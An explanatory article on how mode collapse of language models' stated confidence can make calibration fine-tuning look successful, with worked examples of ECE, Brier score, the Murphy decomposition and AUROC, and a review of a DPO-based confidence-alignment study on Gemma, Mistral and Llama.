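# Mode collapse of confidence outputs as a confound in calibration fine-tuning

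## What are confidence outputs, calibration and mode collapse?

A confidence output is a figure a language model gives for how likely its answer is to be right. It is useful only if it rises and falls with the correctness of the answers, and researchers have tried many ways of fine-tuning models to achieve this. Such training can fail through mode collapse, in which the model gives nearly the same figure for every answer. Some common measures of success can improve when this happens, so a better score does not prove that the training worked.

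### Two kinds of confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) illustrate how this relates to confidence with a multiple-choice question that asks which of five elements is common in the atmosphere. The options are A oxygen, B nitrogen, C gold, D iron and E helium. The prompt ends with the word "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter.

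Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.72 on B, 0.21 on A and 0.03 on the other three letters together. The remaining 0.04 goes to tokens that are not options. The model answers B, and its *internal confidence* is the probability of that letter, 0.72. Kumar and colleagues then divide this by the total probability of the five options, which gives 0.72 / 0.96 = 0.75.

Now suppose the prompt also asks for the probability that the guess is correct, from 0% to 100%, and the model writes "95%" after its letter. This is *verbalized confidence*. The characters "95%" are ordinary tokens, and nothing in how a model generates text forces them to agree with the 0.75. The two kinds of confidence often differ. Kumar and colleagues had models choose a phrase instead of a percentage, and scored "very certain" as 1.0, "fairly certain" as 0.8 and so on down to 0. When asked where you met your best friend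 since kindergarten, GPT-4 chose "school" with an internal confidence of 0.99 and a stated certainty of 0.20. When asked where you would worry about finding a cavity, it chose "teeth" with an internal confidence of 0.69 and a stated certainty of 1.00. Across five sets of questions, the rank correlation between GPT-4's internal and stated confidence was between 0.35 and 0.47. For an early version of GPT-3, it was about zero.

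A model automatically produces an internal confidence with every answer, but only people with access to its probabilities can read it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users and the programs that act on a model's output normally see only the text. They therefore have to rely on the verbalized figure.

### Calibration and discrimination

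A model is *calibrated* if a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are correct. For example, eight in ten of the answers it marks 80% should be correct. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, calls these properties "absolute calibration" and "failure prediction".

A model can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. Suppose a model answers seven of ten questions correctly. If it writes 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. If it writes 99% on the seven right answers and 98% on the three wrong ones, it discriminates perfectly, because a 99% cutoff keeps only the right answers. But it is badly calibrated, because its confidence is at least 98% on every answer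 and its accuracy is 70%.

The most common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. They then average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

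If 60 of 100 answers have 90% confidence and 80% of them are right, while the other 40 have 60% confidence and 55% are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Lower values are better. The result depends on where the bins begin and end, and definitions vary a little between papers. For example, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so its ECE figures are not directly comparable with most others.

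The *Brier score* skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

An answer given with 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A lower score is again better. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes it as penalizing both miscalibration and poor discrimination, whereas ECE covers only miscalibration.

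The usual measure of discrimination alone is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Say a model gave its two right answers 90% and 70%, and its two wrong answers 80% and 70%. Of the four possible pairs, the right answer has higher confidence in two, lower in one and equal in one, so AUROC is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting ten points from each would leave it unchanged but could change ECE a great deal.

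In real measurements, too, confidence signals with similar ECE can differ in discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several sources of confidence, including the model's verbalized confidence and a signal based on consensus in its behavior. The ECEs of these two were 0.036 and 0.043, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the behavioral signal had more than twice the resolution, a component of the Brier score that increases as the accuracy gap between low-confidence and high-confidence answers widens. The pooled ECEs were computed on different sets of questions for each signal, so they are only roughly comparable.

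### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model starts as a *base model*, trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sorts today's methods into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses. Each training example pairs a prompt with a target response, and each update makes the target's tokens more probable. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used SFT to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 13,000 prompts with target responses written by hired labelers. To teach confidence this way, developers write a suitable percentage into each target response.

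*Preference training* works from comparisons. In its original form, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people see two or more responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r$ such that the preferred response tends to score higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward responses with high scores. The usual algorithm is *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and raises or lowers their probabilities accordingly, with a cap on how much any one update can gain by moving a probability. The whole objective is

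$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term is a penalty that grows as the new model's output probabilities drift away from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto single high-reward answers.

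*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. It needs only a fixed set of pairs, each with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability of a response under the model in training, divided by its probability under the frozen copy. DPO then minimizes

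$$\text{DPO loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios equal 1, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0 and the loss for a pair is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight in each update. The formula has no term for accuracy. DPO works the same way whether the two responses are different essays or the same answer followed by two different percentages.

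### Mode collapse

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these networks often learned to produce only a few of the kinds of image in their training data. A mode here is a peak of a probability distribution. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses the term for the tendency of fine-tuned language models to favor a narrow set of responses over the wider range of plausible ones.

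Mode collapse is easiest to see when models are asked for random numbers. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 essay, tested two OpenAI models by asking for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the fine-tuned model text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. The essay first attributed this to RLHF, but a later correction said that text-davinci-002 had apparently not been trained with RLHF. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) repeated the test for numbers from 0 to 10 with several fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1. The fine-tuned models strongly preferred 7, while the base models were much closer to uniform.

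The evidence is against blaming a single training method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages and measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the line of models trained on long reasoning traces from two teacher models, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 4%. In a line with more varied training data, SFT removed 38% and DPO another 23%, so the losses depended on the training data as well as the method.

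*Mode collapse of confidence* is the same phenomenon in the numbers a model gives for its own reliability, which concentrate on one or a few values whatever the question. The cases above concern variation across repeated responses to one prompt, whereas for confidence the relevant variation is across questions. It is fine for a model to write "95%" each time it is given the same easy question, but not if it also writes "95%" for hard questions.

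By that standard, concentration is common even before anyone trains a model on confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put 524 trivia questions to seven such models. On average, they stated at least 95% confidence for 91.7% of their answers, but their accuracy was between 59% and 76%. Two models never stated a confidence below 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and any ranking came from the few answers below the ceiling.

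Larger models also concentrate their confidence figures on a few values, but less completely. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six, including the since-superseded GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that each model's three most common values covered between 78% and 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 for 42% of questions and still reached an AUROC of 0.88. Collapse is therefore a matter of degree, and a model that uses only three values can still separate its right answers from its wrong ones quite well if it uses the lowest value mostly for wrong ones.

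### The confound

A *confound* is a second factor that changes along with the one under study and could produce the same result. If the patients who take a new drug are also younger than those who don't, a better recovery rate may be due to the drug or to their age.

A model's calibration score may improve after fine-tuning because its confidence follows the correctness of its answers more closely, or because its range of confidence values has shrunk toward a value that happens to score well. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) raised a similar possibility in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, which used DPO to align verbalized confidence with internal confidence. They wrote that part of the gain for the model that improved most might be a collapse toward high values.

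The difference matters because people and software use confidence to decide which answers to check. Tian and colleagues consider a system that passes its least confident answers to a human expert. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, add routing, where confidence decides which model handles a question. In automated marking, *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) measures what share of grades can go out without human review while accuracy stays above a target. All of these uses set a threshold and treat answers above it differently from answers below it. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right and gives every one of them a confidence of 80%. Its ECE is zero, but a threshold of 75% lets all 200 mistakes through, and a threshold of 85% sends all 1,000 answers to a person.

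## How can a model that always states the same confidence look well calibrated?

Take a model that gets a share $a$ of its answers right and states the same confidence $c$ every time. All of its answers fall into one bin, so the ECE consists of a single gap, the one between the stated confidence and the overall accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = |c - a|$$

In the Brier score, each right answer adds $(1-c)^2$ and each wrong one adds $c^2$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, write out the resulting average, which rearranges into two parts:

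$$\text{Brier} = a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first part is the square of the ECE. The second depends only on accuracy, so changing $c$ cannot reduce it. AUROC is 0.5 for any $a$ and $c$, because every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one.

If $c$ equals $a$, the ECE is zero, and *CALIBER* gives this case as a reason why ECE can mislead on its own.

Even a model that guesses at random can look well calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a random guesser that puts 25% on each of four options, whatever the question. It is right 25% of the time, so its ECE is zero. A model that puts 100% on the correct option every time also has an ECE of zero. Xiao and colleagues conclude that calibration is not enough without accuracy, and they define the ideal model as the most accurate one among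 those with zero ECE.

Reporting accuracy alongside ECE rules out the random guesser, but not a capable model whose confidence has collapsed. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, showed this with an image classifier that labels 85% of pictures correctly. They estimated its accuracy from 10,000 images, then used that figure as its confidence for each of 40,000 others. Its labels and accuracy stayed the same, but its ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002. Temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one fitted number, only reduced it to 0.026. Chidambaram and Ge point out that several influential calibration papers reported little besides ECE and accuracy, and readers can't detect such a substitution from those two figures.

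The collapse did show in the Brier score, which worsened from 0.227 to 0.275, but that score was computed over the probabilities of all possible labels. A language model that writes "90%" after its answer gives only one probability, and the Brier score for that probability can improve when the model's stated confidence collapses to a single value.

Real language models sometimes state the same confidence for every answer. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) asked several models to sort support tickets into eight categories and state their confidence. With 24 worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, stated 100% on all 1,000 test tickets and got 45.9% of them right. By the formula above, its ECE was 0.541. Gupta then applied isotonic regression, which replaces each stated value with an estimate of how often answers with that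 value are right, learned from a separate set of answers, without reversing the order of any two values. This changed every 100% to 48%, which lowers the ECE to about 0.02 but leaves AUROC at 0.5.

The correction was still useful. Gupta assumed that a ticket sent to the wrong team costs five times as much as having a person sort it, so automatic routing pays only when the answer has at least an 80% chance of being right. At the corrected confidence of 48%, every ticket goes to a person, which is cheaper than relying on a model that is wrong more than half the time. But because the corrected figure is the same for every ticket, it can't identify the ones the model sorted correctly.

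### The Murphy decomposition

The Brier score can improve when discrimination disappears, even though it penalizes poor discrimination. A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 for checking weather forecasts explains why. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation.

Group the answers by stated confidence, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers with confidence $c_k$, and a share $a_k$ of them are right. With $N$ answers in total and overall accuracy $a$,

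$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, *reliability* measures miscalibration, so lower values are better. *Resolution* measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. The formula subtracts it, so higher resolution improves the score. *Uncertainty* is the Brier score of a model that always states its overall accuracy.

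A model with constant confidence has only one group, whose accuracy is the overall accuracy, so resolution is zero. The total is then $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$, the formula from before. A collapse therefore removes the benefit of resolution, but the total still falls if reliability error drops by more than the resolution lost.

Siegert shows that the first two terms are differences between Brier scores. Replacing each stated confidence with the actual accuracy of its group lowers the Brier score by the reliability term. Resolution is how much lower this corrected score is than the score from stating the overall accuracy every time, so it measures how useful the model's confidence would be after the best possible correction. A model with good resolution and bad reliability needs only such a correction, but no relabeling can recover differences between answers that all have the same confidence.

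The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare between models of different accuracy. It is largest at 50% accuracy and falls toward zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. The random guesser has a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A model that gets half its answers right and always states 50% has a worse score, 0.25, although it is twice as accurate.

The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if each group contains a single confidence value. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe) showed that wider bins require two more terms for the variation inside them. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which used ten bins, the sum of the three terms differed from the Brier score of verbalized confidence by 0.003 to 0.006. Models usually state only a few round percentages, so researchers can often avoid this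 discrepancy by grouping answers by their exact stated confidence.

### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Before any calibration training, it states 70% confidence on 800 of the questions and gets 760 of those right. It states 45% on the other 200 and gets 140 right. Its accuracy is 95% in the first group and 70% in the second, so it is underconfident by 25 percentage points in both, and its ECE is 0.25.

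Reliability is 0.25² = 0.0625. Resolution is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.01, and uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The Brier score is then 0.0625 − 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1425.

AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 900 × 100 = 90,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 760 × 60 = 45,600 of them. Another 38,800 pairs are ties and count half, so the AUROC is (45,600 + 19,400) / 90,000, or 0.72.

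Now training makes the model state 90% on every question, without changing its answers. The ECE drops to zero and the Brier score falls by more than a third, to 0.09. Those two scores alone make the training look very successful, but it has made the mistakes harder to find. Before training, a person with time to check 200 answers could check the ones marked 45% and find 60 of the 100 mistakes. After training, they could only pick 200 at random and would find about 20.

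Successful training would have taught the model to state 95% on the first group and 70% on the second. ECE would again be zero, the Brier score would be 0.08, and AUROC would stay at 0.72 because the answers would still rank in the same order by confidence.

| Model | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: 70% or 45% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1425 | 0.72 |
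| Collapsed: always 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated: 95% or 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Collapsed, on a test with 50% accuracy | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The collapsed model and the calibrated one have the same ECE. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.01, much less than the 0.0525 that the model gained by collapsing. With 200 test questions instead of 1,000, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.006, so researchers could easily miss it.

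### When a collapse helps and when it hurts

The last row of the table shows the same collapsed model on a harder test, where it gets only half the questions right. It still states 90%, so its ECE is 0.40. Its score on the first test was perfect only because its accuracy there was also 90%.

A model that discriminates is less vulnerable to such a change. Suppose a new test has 200 questions of the easier kind from the example and 800 of the harder kind. If accuracy on each kind stays the same, overall accuracy is now 75%. The calibrated model gives a confidence of 70% more often, so its mean confidence also falls to 75% and its ECE remains zero. The collapsed model's ECE rises to 0.15 because its confidence stays the same. Wang and colleagues observed a pattern similar to the collapsed model's in a model trained with a reward for calibration. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of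 two mathematics tests, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

If the answers themselves don't change, a collapse to a value $c$ looks like progress on ECE exactly when $|c - a|$ is smaller than the old ECE. It looks like progress on the Brier score exactly when $(c-a)^2$ is smaller than the old reliability term minus the old resolution term.

In the example, that difference is 0.0625 − 0.01 = 0.0525, and any constant confidence from 68% to 100% would have improved both scores. Even always stating 100% confidence would have cut the ECE from 0.25 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.1425 to 0.10. The original model was accurate but underconfident, so raising its confidence by almost any amount brought it closer to its accuracy.

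A model that always states the same high confidence can look well calibrated if its accuracy is also high, even if it was not underconfident beforehand. A model that always states 95% has an ECE of 0.05 if it is right 90% of the time, and 0.35 if it is right 60% of the time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can produce "deceptively low values" of ECE where accuracy is high, and calls this a known weakness of the metric. The low score is not always an improvement, because a model that was already well calibrated at 90% accuracy would have a slightly higher ECE after moving to a constant 95%.

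A collapse toward high confidence usually worsens the calibration of a model that was already overconfident. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and states 80% on every answer has an ECE of 0.20. If it moves to stating 95% on every answer, its ECE rises to 0.35. If an overconfident model's ECE falls instead, a collapse toward the top of the scale is a less likely explanation.

Models whose confidence varies a lot but carries no information are an exception. Suppose a model states 99% on half of its answers and 61% on the other half, and gets 80% right in both halves. Its mean confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but its ECE is 0.19, and a collapse to 90% would reduce that to 0.10. The collapse wouldn't harm discrimination, because the original confidences didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

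Fine-tuning can also improve the scores by changing the answers. Yang and colleagues show that when a model's confidence is constant and above 50%, its Brier score falls as accuracy rises, and so does its ECE as long as the confidence is at or above the accuracy. A model that always states 95% and goes from 70% to 80% accuracy reduces its ECE from 0.25 to 0.15 and its Brier score from 0.2725 to 0.1825, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

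The effect is visible in comparisons between real models. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models on several datasets and found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE, so the more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE. The more accurate models may also have had better confidence signals, but a lower ECE after training still needs a check on accuracy as well as on discrimination.

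### Similar ECE, different resolution

Few models state exactly one value, but the same problem can arise when confidence varies. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the verbalized confidence of four models had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27, which isotonic regression reduced to between 0.005 and 0.032. The corrected confidence was excellent as measured by ECE, but its AUROC before correction was only 0.53 to 0.60. A correction that preserves the order of the values can't change AUROC much. In Gupta's experiments, the same kind of correction changed it by at most 0.007.

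*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (October 2026) tested whether ECE can distinguish better confidence signals from worse ones. It covers five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six question sets, three factual and three requiring mathematical reasoning. For each model, it uses 500 questions from each set and reserves 100 of them for the final test.

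The researchers compared three signals. For the verbal one, the model chose among five labels from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to probabilities. For the behavioral one, they sampled ten answers to the same question and measured how well the answers agreed. For the internal one, they used the output of a probe rather than the probability of the answer tokens. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations before the model starts to answer.

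Before running the study, the researchers committed to predicting that the behavioral signal would be the best calibrated, followed by the internal signal and then the verbal one. The prediction would pass only if the gap in ECE between the best and worst signals was statistically distinguishable from zero. ECE was 0.0356 for the verbal signal, 0.0368 for the internal signal and 0.0427 for the behavioral signal. The prediction failed because the 95% confidence interval for the largest gap, 0.0071, ran from −0.016 to 0.027 and so included zero.

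Not every signal was usable for every model and question set, and the verbal signal covered about half as many questions as the others. A fairer comparison than these pooled figures uses the 842 test questions that have all three signals, of which the models got 28% right:

| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.0366 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Internal (probe) | 0.0500 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
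| Behavioral | 0.0704 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

On these questions, ECE ranks the signals in the opposite order from resolution and the Brier score. Always stating 28% would give a Brier score of about 0.202. The verbal signal improves on that by 0.031 and the behavioral signal by 0.056.

The verbal signal has a low ECE because it clusters near the average accuracy. The researchers had recalibrated it separately for each model and question set, and in nine of the ten combinations behind these 842 questions, the recalibrated signal never rose above 50%. Recalibration pulls a weak signal toward the average accuracy, as in Gupta's experiment, where it turned a constant 100% into a constant 48%. Some of the verbal signal's remaining resolution may not reflect knowledge of individual questions. Average accuracy differs between the ten combinations, so a signal that stays near each combination's average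 would show some resolution once the researchers pool the combinations.

The behavioral signal's two-to-one advantage in resolution may not hold elsewhere, because the matched comparison covers only a third of the original combinations and all the models are small and from one family. The reversal, however, follows from the decomposition and does not depend on the particular model. It can occur whenever one signal stays close to the average accuracy while another varies more widely and has somewhat larger calibration errors but separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

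## What happened when DPO was used to match stated confidence to internal confidence?

Scores that ignore correctness can also improve when a model's confidence concentrates on a few values. Zhang and colleagues proposed Direct Confidence Alignment (DCA), which uses DPO to make a model state the confidence that its own token probabilities imply. They tested it on the instruction-tuned versions of three small open models, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Stated and internal confidence moved closer together in Gemma but further apart in the other two models. A student workshop at ACL 2025 accepted the paper, which Zhang and colleagues then posted in December 2025.

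### How the training pairs worked

The researchers gave the model a multiple-choice question and asked it to reply with only a letter followed by the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the letter was correct. They used the probability the model assigned to the letter as its internal confidence, and could extract a stated confidence from more than 95% of responses.

Suppose the model answers B with an internal confidence of 62% but writes "95%". This response becomes the rejected half of a training pair, and the chosen half is the same response with 95% changed to 62%. Both halves answer B whether or not B is right, so the pairs carry no information about correctness.

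DCA therefore trains stated confidence to match internal confidence, and a gain means only that two signals from the same model agree better. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this improves calibration only if the internal signal was the better calibrated of the two. If a model is right on 60% of a group of questions, states 70% confidence and has an internal confidence of 95%, perfect alignment would raise its calibration error on that group from 10 points to 35.

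The internal signal may be unreliable. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that supervised fine-tuning produces well-calibrated token probabilities, while DPO and reinforcement learning make them overconfident.

The training set had 9,348 pairs, which the researchers generated separately for each model from its own responses. Half the questions came from CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension on everyday stories, and half from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They evaluated the models on 4,379 other questions from these two sources and from two datasets not used in training, OpenBookQA (a science test) and TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods).

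### The loss function

Zhang and colleagues did not use the standard DPO loss. To avoid overfitting, they chose a variant called identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced. The standard loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and the rejected response widens. If one response always wins, the best solution gives the other a probability of zero, however strong the penalty for leaving the original model. IPO sets a finite target for the gap. With $\rho(y)$ as in the DPO loss, the formula is

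$$\text{IPO loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

With $\beta$ = 0.1, the target is 5, so training should multiply the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by about 148.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this target is the same for every pair. Replacing 95% with 94% requires as much separation as replacing 95% with 30%, because the loss treats the two numbers as different strings of text and the formula doesn't include the distance between them.

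The DPO loss also leaves most of the confidence scale unconstrained. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, only two of which appear in the training pairs. The loss fixes the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, but the third can have any probability. Similarly, a DCA pair that contrasts 62% with 95% doesn't determine how often the model writes 45% on that question. That depends on other pairs and the model's existing tendencies.

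The training was fairly light, but it still changed the stated confidence of two of the models a lot. The researchers updated only LoRA adapters, which are small weight matrices added to a model, in three passes through the data. Their learning rate was 0.000001, a tenth of the typical value for adapters in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the guide to a widely used implementation.

### What the measures capture

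For each answer, the researchers subtracted internal confidence from stated confidence. They call the difference "calibration error", but it's a different quantity from ECE because it doesn't involve accuracy. The word "gap" is less confusing. They report four measures:

- *Spearman's rank correlation* between stated and internal confidence, which is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
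- The *mean absolute gap*, which is the average size of the gap in percentage points, ignoring its sign.
- The *standard deviation of the gap*, which measures how much the gap varies from answer to answer.
- The *standard error of the gap*, which estimates how much the average gap would vary between samples of questions.

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. Each model answered the same questions before and after training, so if one measure improves, the other must too, and the two improvements count as a single piece of evidence.

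The table gives the averages over the four question sets, before and after training:

| Model | Rank correlation | Mean absolute gap | Standard deviation of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34 → 0.42 | 9.91 → 5.03 | 16.97 → 13.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 → 0.13 | 22.46 → 48.93 | 25.63 → 22.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 → 0.23 | 38.67 → 44.53 | 41.69 → 22.88 |

Four of these averages differ by half a point from those Zhang and colleagues printed, because the printed averages don't match their results for the individual question sets. For example, they give Mistral's mean gap before training as 22.96 and Llama's after training as 44.03. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

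### Gemma's improvement and the collapse hypothesis

Gemma improved on every measure and every question set. The biggest gains were on TruthfulQA, where the mean gap fell from 10.74 to 5.06 points and the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.51. Because TruthfulQA was not in the training data, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the better alignment generalizes to unseen questions. But a model that had learned to write a high number for every question would also do so on unseen ones.

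They raised that possibility themselves. Before training, both of Gemma's confidence signals were already mostly between 90% and 100%, so a clear majority of the chosen responses had a number in that range. Training may have reinforced this bias, and part of the gain may come from a collapse toward high values. Cacioli's trivia test provides independent evidence about the starting point, since Gemma-2-9B was one of the two models that never stated a confidence below 50%.

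The paper's appendix seems to provide evidence against new mode collapse, since it describes both of Gemma's confidence distributions as not significantly changed by training. However, the mean gap fell by only five points, and a shift in stated confidence from 90% to 95% on most answers could account for that. Such a shift would be easy to miss by eye because stated confidence was already concentrated in the top tenth of the scale. The paper shows the distributions as charts and does not report how many answers shared the most common value.

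The rise in correlation is better evidence against a collapse. A model that always outputs the same number doesn't rank its answers, so a complete collapse would have removed the correlation. The rise from 0.32 to 0.39 on OpenBookQA's roughly 500 questions could by itself be due to chance, but the correlation rose on all four datasets.

A partial collapse can still raise the correlation between stated and internal confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 90 with an internal confidence of 98% and ten with 70%. Before training, it states 60% on 14 answers, including five of the ten less certain ones, and 90% on the other 86. The mean absolute gap between stated and internal confidence is 11.4 points, and the correlation is 0.35. After training, it states 90% on two of the ten less certain answers and 98% on everything else. The mean absolute gap falls to 2.6 points, the correlation rises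 to 0.43, and the standard deviation of the signed gap falls from 10.9 to 8.0 points.

All the measures have improved, yet the model now gives the same number for 98 answers, up from 86. It gives a lower number to only two of its ten less certain answers, down from five. The correlation rose because the nine false alarms disappeared. Gemma's results fit this kind of change about as well as they fit a real improvement in how closely its stated confidence follows its internal confidence.

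The averages also hide some large gaps. After training, Gemma's mean absolute gap on OpenBookQA was 5.06 points with a standard deviation of 16.83, which is only possible if most gaps were small and some exceeded 50 points. Since Gemma's stated confidence was nearly always high, the most likely explanation is a small group of answers with low internal confidence but high stated confidence, which are the answers a user would most want to be warned about.

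Gemma's accuracy barely changed with training, ending at 86% on OpenBookQA, 80% on CosmosQA, 72% on MMLU and 61% on TruthfulQA. If its average stated confidence was about 95%, it was overconfident by 9 points on OpenBookQA and 34 points on TruthfulQA. ECE can't be lower than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so Gemma would have been badly calibrated on TruthfulQA, the dataset where its alignment improved most.

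### Mistral and Llama moved down the scale

After training, Mistral stated a confidence between 40% and 50% on most questions. The mean gap between its stated and internal confidence more than doubled, and on CosmosQA it rose from 19.53 to 52.47 points. Since stated confidence was usually 40–50%, a gap of about 50 points means that internal confidence was typically 90% or higher. Stated confidence also followed internal confidence less closely, especially on TruthfulQA, where the correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.06.

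Llama's stated confidence shifted toward the 0% to 50% range. Its mean gap grew on three of the four sets and stayed about the same on TruthfulQA. The correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.24 on CosmosQA but rose slightly on MMLU, from 0.18 to 0.22. Before training, the standard deviation of Llama's gap was over 40 points, while its internal confidence lay mainly between 25% and 50%, so its stated confidence must have varied widely. Llama therefore probably lost more variety in its stated confidence than either of the other models.

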